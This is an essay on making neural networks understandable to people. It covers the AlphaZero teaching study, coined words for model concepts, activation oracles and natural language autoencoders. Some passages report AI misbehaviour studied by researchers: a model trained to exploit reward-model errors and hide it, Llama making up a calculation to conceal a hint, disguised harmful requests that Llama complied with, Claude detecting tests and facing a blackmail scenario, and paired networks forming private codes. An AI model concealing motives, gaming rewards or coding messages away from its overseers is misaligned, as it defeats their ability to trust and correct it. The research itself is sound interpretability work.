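A short summary of a network could be accurate on every question a reader cares about and still be unusable to that reader, because a short text can depend on concepts that take years to learn. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism fit on a T-shirt, but someone who has never studied calculus cannot understand them. A readable summary therefore has to use concepts that people already have or can learn. Some researchers and philosophers think writing such a summary will sometimes be impossible, and others think it is always possible in principle.

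### Explanations beyond any human

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of very capable AI systems will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to a human. For example, if a system weighs 100 facts about a mortgage applicant, a list of all 100 would not help the applicant, and naming only the two most important would be inaccurate.

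Yampolskiy argues that some possible minds are too large for any person to fully understand. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and these minds have far more, so a person cannot have a separate mental state for each of theirs.

This conclusion doesn't follow if people can understand a system by learning its rules. A mileage counter could have so many wheels that it has more possible readings than a brain has states. A child could still learn how it works, because each wheel moves forward one place when the wheel to its right completes a turn. Yampolskiy's argument does apply to a mind whose states follow no short rule, but no short account of such a mind would exist for anyone to read.

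Yampolskiy also compares people to a weak class of machine. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether brackets match at every depth of nesting, because it eventually runs out of states to keep count, while a machine with unlimited memory can. Yampolskiy thinks people would similarly fail to follow some explanations from a superintelligent system. But a person can keep count with pencil and paper, and the superintelligent system would also have finite memory. Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people belong to the same class of machine as the system, but his claim is about what they can do in practice.

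Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. He treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. This argument is less convincing, because he accepts that translating a decision into a conjecture may not preserve what the decision was about. Any decision a program reaches also has a trace of the steps that produced it, even if nobody can read that trace.

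In his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory, however much time it had. Monkeys cannot grasp some things that people can, and McGinn saw no reason to think that people are the first animals without such gaps. He argued that humans are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, because neither looking inward nor studying the brain could supply the missing concept. This argument does not carry over directly to neural networks, since researchers can observe both a network's behaviour and every number inside it. But people might still be unable to form some of the concepts needed to connect the two.

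### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, much as any general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that another can. On this view, humans crossed a threshold in their evolution that monkeys never reached, so a more intelligent being could think faster and remember more than people but could not understand anything that people in principle couldn't. People would be limited only by speed and memory, which they can extend with tools.

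The claim about computers is well established, but it shows only that a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of a network's computation, not that they could understand it. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can build any concept from ones they already have, in steps they are able to take. McGinn would deny this, and past discoveries can't settle the disagreement. Deutsch can list many ideas that once seemed incomprehensible and are now understood, but people would not know about the ideas they had failed to reach.

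Suppose the best account of a network fits on ten pages, but a reader would need a thousand years of full-time study to learn its terms. Yampolskiy would call the account incomprehensible in practice, while Deutsch would call it comprehensible and say the reader needs a longer life or better tools. They would agree that nobody alive today will understand it unaided.

Tools might help less than Deutsch suggests. A notebook can store definitions, but most of the thousand years might go into grasping how the terms depend on one another. If a computer does that work and gives the reader only the answers, the reader, much like the woman with the certificate for the Pythagorean triples theorem, knows the result but cannot say why it holds. However, better teaching can shorten the time it takes to learn something. Calculus was at the frontier of mathematics in the seventeenth century, and teenagers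 now learn it at school because later teachers found better ways to present it. An AI system might be able to shorten the thousand years in the same way.

For someone who wants a summary, then, the most important question is how long a reader would take to learn the concepts. The abstract arguments provide little information about this, but researchers can investigate it by trying to teach people a concept taken from a machine.

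### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts nevertheless correspond to patterns in its network, so people and machines can arrive at some of the same concepts independently. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

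AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a list of numbers v that would separate them:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

Here z⁺ is the network's activation for a position in the preferred continuation, and z⁻ is its activation at the same step of a worse one. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose absolute values had the smallest sum, which is usually a list made up mostly of zeros. They treated each list as a candidate concept. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the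 best move.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each of the candidate concepts could be taught. They collected example positions for each one and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had seldom found the right moves in such positions, then tested it on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they compared the activations produced by 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those from grandmasters' games, and kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's. That removed another 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates. The novelty test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some human may still have had the same idea.

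The students were four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

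| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, and in one continuation AlphaZero could gain by giving up its queen, the most valuable piece. The grandmaster called the idea clever. He or she had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying, and solved two of four new ones afterward.

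This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If each of the ten concepts whose scores changed had been equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would have gone up about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much the average varies by chance) of 0.12. That standard error seems too low, because the counts they report imply at least 0.32. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

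The lack of a control group is a larger problem. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The researchers ran this comparison with their AI student, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. But the student also got better at unrelated positions, and the grandmasters may have too. They might just have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level are already used to looking for moves that aren't obvious. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, even though the researchers divided them at random.

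The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without reading a description of any of them. The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. Their best description of the concept in the bishop puzzle is that it uses the opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term and preventive goals, but this description would not tell a player what to do. The study is therefore some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, but it doesn't show that anyone can write them down in a summary.

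Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* reports that even top Go players do not understand all of the moves that AI programs make. One says that learning from AI is more about developing a gut feeling than reasoning through each move. A player who learns this way can use what they have learned in new games but may be unable to explain it to anyone else.

### Coining words for machine concepts

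If existing words do not fit a machine's concepts, people could invent new ones. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose new words both for human concepts that machines need to learn and for machine concepts that people need to learn. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks.

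Hewitt and colleagues argue that a long description in ordinary English is no substitute for a word, since people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. A word also takes up less of a reader's limited working memory than a paragraph does. If a concept takes 200 words to define and comes up 50 times in a report, repeating the definition would take 10,000 words, while defining a term once and reusing it would take about 250.

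A new word can also prevent a false sense of familiarity. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, because "sentiment" suggests that the network's concept is the same as the human one.

Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and adjusting only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, until requests containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model rate its own answers and trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers that were "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 to answers that were "extremely not" good. When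 asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. A person could learn from this that Gemma tends to give its own refusals low ratings.

A model can also try to define a new word itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and giving wrong answers. On average, using the word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma a dozen questions about each word, had a stronger model condense the replies into a description, and replaced the word with the description. This moved Gemma 83% of the way, compared with 25% for the first synonym Gemma offered for each word.

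Some of the synonyms worked on models but would make no sense to an English speaker. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut another Google model's typical reply from 37 sentences to 4.

The example shows a weakness in the test. Putting a description back into a model measures whether the model can use it, so a description can pass even if people find it meaningless or take it to mean something false. A summary for human readers needs to be tested on them, for example by asking them to predict how the model will respond to the new word.

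Most of the seven concepts were also already familiar to people. A better test of the proposal is a word that Hewitt and colleagues trained to mean "more probable according to Gemini", a stronger model. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when it saw a few examples instead. This shows that a word can convey an unfamiliar concept from one model to another, but a person may have no idea what the answers have in common. Hewitt and colleagues accept that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. They think a new word will help only if the concept is just beyond what readers already know, so that they can grasp it with some guidance.

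### Explanation as a conversation

Readers differ in what they already know, so a fixed text will be too hard for some and too simple for others. In 2025, Been Kim, who worked on the chess study and both papers about coined words, proposed with colleagues that language models should explain themselves through conversation, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model would estimate what the reader knows, adapt its explanations to that, and help the reader understand the model better.

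In one of the chess study's final puzzles, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because the opponent could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep an extra pawn. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero treats the rook as badly placed on its new square and keeps advancing a pawn. While studying the concept, the grandmaster had seen only the continuations the researchers supplied. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. A player could then find out why a tempting alternative fails without having to study every other alternative.

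The main objection is that a system that can adapt an explanation to a reader's understanding can also exploit the reader's weaknesses. Yampolskiy warns that advanced AI systems could use their knowledge of people to give them believable but false explanations. Kim and her colleagues accept that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety questions when the model might be deceptive. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because each reader has a different conversation with the model and influences what it says. In chess, a player who doubts AlphaZero's reply can play the position out or consult another program. Someone who asks a language model about its own workings may have no independent check, and a conversation that goes well may leave them more confident in a wrong explanation.

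## Language models trained to describe the inside of other models

Researchers can ask a language model about its own workings, or they can train a second model to read the first one's activations and describe them in English. Training a second model is the most direct attempt so far to have an AI system explain a computation too large for anyone to read. Much of its appeal is that tracing the computation by hand takes so much work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used such a tool to examine new models before releasing them.

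### Tracing a computation by hand

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrives at its answer to one prompt. The points in a graph are features, patterns in the activations that researchers can often match to a concept, and the lines show which features contributed to which others. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an example in which the Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

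This is a good mechanistic summary of one answer. It fits in a sentence (the model gets from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin), and it led to a prediction that could have failed. But to draw the graph, the researchers had to train a substitute network that imitates Claude with more readable components. The graph directly describes the substitute, which could match Claude's outputs while working differently. The Sacramento test partly reduces this concern because Claude itself produced that answer. Each graph also took a lot of human effort. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the method cannot keep up with models that have millions of features and run billions of times a day.

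In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated a related task, labeling individual neurons in GPT-2. A language model read the passages on which a neuron was most active and wrote a label for what they had in common. The researchers scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. A label can score well by naming something that merely tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to, and it may then fail on different data. Each label also describes one neuron in isolation, so even a complete set would not explain how the neurons together produced a particular answer.

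### Models that answer questions about activations

A language model produces an activation at every layer for every token it processes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Two methods from December 2025 let researchers ask questions about these lists in plain English.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, language models that take an activation as part of their input and answer a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know the answer. For example, they can instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics and then take an activation from the conversation.

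In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that this limits the training to things researchers know how to label. The oracle can also use hints in the question to build a plausible answer. When they trained their own oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

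*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part system meant to make such answers easier to check. An encoder compares each activation with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and keeps only the 16 most active. A language model called the decoder then receives those concepts and a question, and writes an answer. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions. The researchers first trained both parts on web text by having the decoder predict 16 tokens of a passage from the concepts found in the previous 16. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what a model assumes about its user.

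In one test, the researchers asked Llama for a very large prime number and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually made up a clever calculation. The decoder was more likely than Llama to report the hint, especially when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit. In another test, they disguised harmful requests so that Llama would comply. When they presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. With a different disguise, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success. Limiting the decoder to a short list of concepts makes its answers easier to trace, but the list sometimes leaves out what the reader needs to know.

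Tracing the decoder's answer back to its concepts does not always settle whether the answer is right. Llama usually gives user safety as its reason for refusing a harmful request, but the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of 50 such cases. In 48 of the 50, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts, but the label also mentions full stops and future events, so this is weak support for the decoder's answer. The evidence is better for the decoder's answers about a well-known mistake, Llama's claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases, date-related concepts were active in over 90%, and earlier researchers had corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

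### How natural language autoencoders work

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that needs neither a question nor a known answer. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a more restricted form. In an NLA, that form is English text. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study.

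The first part, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of an activation, with the activation itself inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets of text. The second part, the reconstructor, reads only this text and calculates a list of numbers that should match the original activation. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstructor's output, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

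L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the reconstructor's average squared error and V is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of all activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If V were 0.50 and L were 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

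Training cannot start from plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the score is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

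Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. The verbaliser describes a batch of activations and receives a larger reward for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors, which makes it more likely to write similar ones later. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to produce a closer match to the real activation from each description. This training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

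The formula for L doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even though their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbaliser's choice of words has moved since the warm start. The descriptions are in English because the verbaliser wrote English after the warm start and the penalty keeps it close to that starting point.

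An NLA is a form of lossy compression. At 16 bits per number, a Llama-sized activation takes up about 65,000 bits. A description of 500 tokens, roughly the maximum length, can contain at most about 8,300 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The verbaliser has to omit something, and training favours omitting whatever matters least for reconstruction, which may include details that matter to a reader.

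### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that touched on suicide and mentioned vodka. An obvious guess is that the word "vodka" caused the switch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the conversation token by token. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

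They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often each description named a language. The descriptions regularly named the language of the eventual reply long before the model began to write in it. They hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the verbaliser was not naming languages at random.

The model seemed fixed on a language that nothing in the prompt justified, so the researchers suspected a mistake in its training data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model could have learned to look for faint signs of a user's native language and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

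The descriptions repeated a theme where it did not belong, but they did not explain why. People worked out what could have caused it and where to look for proof. Even so, the researchers find it hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led them to the same discovery.

### Comparing the descriptions with behaviour

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already chosen a rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the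 difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit may just have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered activation may work like an extra sentence in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the state affects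 the choice but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs on activations that no text had produced. They combined the activations for three words, for example by calculating king − man + woman. In four open models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the word that completes the analogy, here "queen", and hardly any named the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the verbaliser responds to the activation, since there was no original passage for it to recover.

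NLAs can also bring out information that a model does not give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period when books were written. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased each question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so these questions would not show whether an NLA adds anything for the strongest models.

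Anthropic has mainly used NLAs to look for things a model leaves out of its replies. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe Claude's suspicions directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but point out that this state might represent only the artificial style of the prompts. The measure can also miss suspicion that Claude states openly. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, it detected less suspicion than Claude had expressed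 in its written reasoning.

The auditing experiment had a known right answer, because researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because a made-up research paper in its training data listed this as something reward models rate highly. An AI agent then questioned the model and tried to find the motive behind its odd habits. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for examining activations.

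The NLA therefore made success at least four times as likely, although the agents still failed more than five times in six. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer often described individual habits but not the motive behind them. The NLA did not help agents that could search the early training data, because they found the made-up paper almost immediately.

### False claims in the descriptions

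Even useful descriptions contain many confabulations. The description of the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that the rate stayed roughly flat through training even as the reconstruction score rose.

The NLA's general claims were more reliable than its specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, it correctly gave the topic as the Joseon dynasty but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

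*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much picking the best of several descriptions reduces false claims. About 75% of the claims in a randomly chosen description were false. When a judge that could check the facts chose the most truthful of five descriptions, the figure fell only to 69%.

These rates are for claims about the text, which anyone with the text can check. No one has a comparable rate for claims about what the model is doing with the text, for example that it is trying to mislead a grader. The verbaliser is a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation does not contain. They also cannot tell which part of an activation led to a particular claim.

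### What the reconstruction test rewards

A reconstruction test scores a description by how well someone can rebuild the original activation from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that such a test can show that a description identifies an activation, but not that it explains what the activation does. Suppose the first half of a description lists the apologetic words that produce an activation, such as "sorry", and the second half adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor needs only the first half, deleting the second half would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second half does affect the score, it is rewarded for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not it is true.

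They compare the description to a witness's account of a suspect, which may be good enough for the police to find him but wrong about what he did. Changing the activation would be a better test, because only the true description would predict how the model's behaviour changes. In the Dallas example, the prediction was that the answer would become "Sacramento".

The developers of NLAs largely agree, and they confirmed each of their case studies with another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is easiest for the claims that need it least. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme by changing the rhyme, but there may be no independent way to check a description suggesting that a model is hiding its goals. This is a fair criticism of using the descriptions as evidence about a model's motives. It matters less when researchers only need to identify the model's state. In the Russian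 case, they needed only the repeated word "Russian" and did not have to trust any explanation in the descriptions of why it was there.

There is some direct evidence that a good reconstruction can come from an unhelpful text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the original passage instead of a description. It explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for an NLA that could read the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens. Copying a few words therefore achieves much of the score, but it would teach nothing to a reader who already has the passage.

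They also tracked several abilities during training. All improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved mathematics problems and at indicating when a book was written. The verbaliser may have been replacing information that readers would want with information that helps the reconstructor more.

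A summary should also help its reader answer new questions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did not improve predictions over using the transcript alone. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better descriptions of them would not help.

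### How many claims the score depends on

Dingeto measured how much the score depends on individual claims, using an NLA that Anthropic's researchers had released for Qwen-2.5-7B. The NLA's descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from them, replaced each in turn with a false alternative, and ran the edited description through the reconstructor. If the score fell by more than a set threshold, Dingeto counted the score as depending on that claim.

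| Fall in score needed to count | Share of claims that counted |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

Dingeto calls these figures lower bounds because the test often misses information that is there. In a control with topics known to be in the activation, a similar procedure detected them only 28% of the time. The figures mean that for nearly all specific claims, a false version would have scored about as well as the original, not that 98% of the claims were false.

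The score came mostly from the general subject of the text. Paraphrasing a description kept 89% of its score, but masking the words that carry its content left only 4%. Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation in any readable form. Dingeto fitted probes, which are simple formulas that read one piece of information from an activation, and found them about three times less accurate on specific facts than on the general subject. A truthful verbaliser would leave such facts out, but the reconstruction test does not reward it for doing so.

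### Private codes

The two halves of an NLA could also develop a code, in which words mean something to the reconstructor that they don't mean to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. If the reconstructor relied on exact wording or order, its scores should have dropped sharply, but they fell only slightly. The researchers found little evidence of hidden codes, though they think enough further training would probably produce some.

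Dingeto found codes in a much simpler setting, where every fact was known. Small networks learned to process stories made by filling in a template with details such as a name, a place and an object. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The verbaliser wrote that Mia was at the market carrying a mirror, and the reconstruction scored 0.94. Replacing the false word "market" lowered the score by 0.10, and replacing "mirror", also false, lowered it by 0.11. Replacing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor had apparently learned to get useful information from the two false words.

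Such codes appeared in all five runs of ordinary training. Dingeto gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor to confirm that the codes were private to each pair. The share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

The two sets of results may not conflict, because Dingeto's networks were tiny and the stories used a small fixed vocabulary that makes a code easy to set up. But a French translation of "at the market" still refers to a market, so translating or paraphrasing might not break such a code. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better test for the large NLAs as well.

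### Training for truth

Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding the verbaliser for true claims made its descriptions vague. They applied the reward throughout training, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbaliser placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The one rewarded for truth mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture, which was less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

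They had more success when they added the reward only for a final 50 rounds, after the usual 500. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, while vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. They also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. The combined version did better than an ordinary NLA on most of their tests, though not at judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them, and the training did not directly improve their accuracy.

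Dingeto tried rewarding a verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on, but the verbaliser mostly learned to rearrange its sentences. Training the model under study worked better. As it learned to predict text, the model also had to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple linear formula could read from its activations. New verbalisers for the story networks then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. In Pythia-160M, a small model of real text, the researcher chose 64 common words. About 45% of the words the verbaliser reported were in the text, compared with 6% without the extra training.

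Queloz and Beckmann expected that training for prediction alone would give a model no incentive to store what it has learned in a readable form. Dingeto's method adds such an incentive, and for 64 words it barely worsened the model's predictions. But it has to be part of the model's own training, and most of the benefit disappeared within a few hundred steps when training continued without it. It also covers only what someone chose in advance, so it could not have helped with a surprise like the Russian replies. Even for the chosen words, a probe was more accurate than the verbaliser, so some of the information in the activation was missing from the text.

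### More text than anyone can read

An NLA condenses each activation but produces far more text than the model it describes. It writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so describing a 10,000-token conversation at just one layer would take 5 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 3.75 million words, or 33 working days of reading. Descriptions of a million-token run by an AI agent would take 13 working years to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical even to generate descriptions for more than about 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose which parts of longer transcripts to examine.

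Bazzani and Mossing reduced the amount of text by training a verbaliser to describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. With their limit of 150 tokens per description, a 10,000-token conversation would need only 40 descriptions, which a person could read in about 20 minutes. But averaging hides anything that appears only briefly. In models trained to conceal a secret word, the word was easiest to detect at a single token, and wider averages made it harder to find. When Qwen invented a record it could not look up, signs of this were spread across the invented passage, and averaging helped until the window became wider than the passage. A reader who does not yet know what to look for therefore cannot choose the right width.

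Even a complete set of descriptions would not amount to a mechanistic summary, because each describes what the model represents at a single point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model follows. Another language model could search the descriptions or condense them into a report, but many of the specific claims it would draw on are false.

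## AI summaries of long texts, large programs and datasets

People use language models far more often to summarise ordinary material, such as books, programs and collections of conversations, than to describe activations. These summaries are easier to test, because anyone can check a claim against the original. Researchers have measured how much they leave out, how often they are wrong, and whether they help people understand the original.

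### Summarising by levels

A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. To summarise a longer text, one can split it into parts, have the model summarise each part, and join the summaries. If the result is still too long, one can repeat these steps until one short text remains.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books this way (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had a context window of 2,048 tokens. People wrote example summaries and chose between the model's attempts for one step at a time, so they never had to read an entire book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

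About 5% of the summaries were as good as ones that people wrote. Many of the others left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the final model's best-rated summary began with the 2008 election and skipped his childhood and marriage, which the best human summary covered. A summary from an earlier version of the model included two sentences about a woman called Laura who had breast cancer.

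### How much detail survives

Suppose someone wants to reduce a billion words, most of a working life's reading, to 1,000. If each level of summary is a tenth as long as the one before, this takes six levels. A model that summarizes 10,000 words at a time has to write 111,111 summaries. A detail with a 90% chance of being kept at each level has a 0.9⁶ chance, or about 53%, of reaching the final summary. For nine details in ten to reach it, the chance at each level would have to be over 98%.

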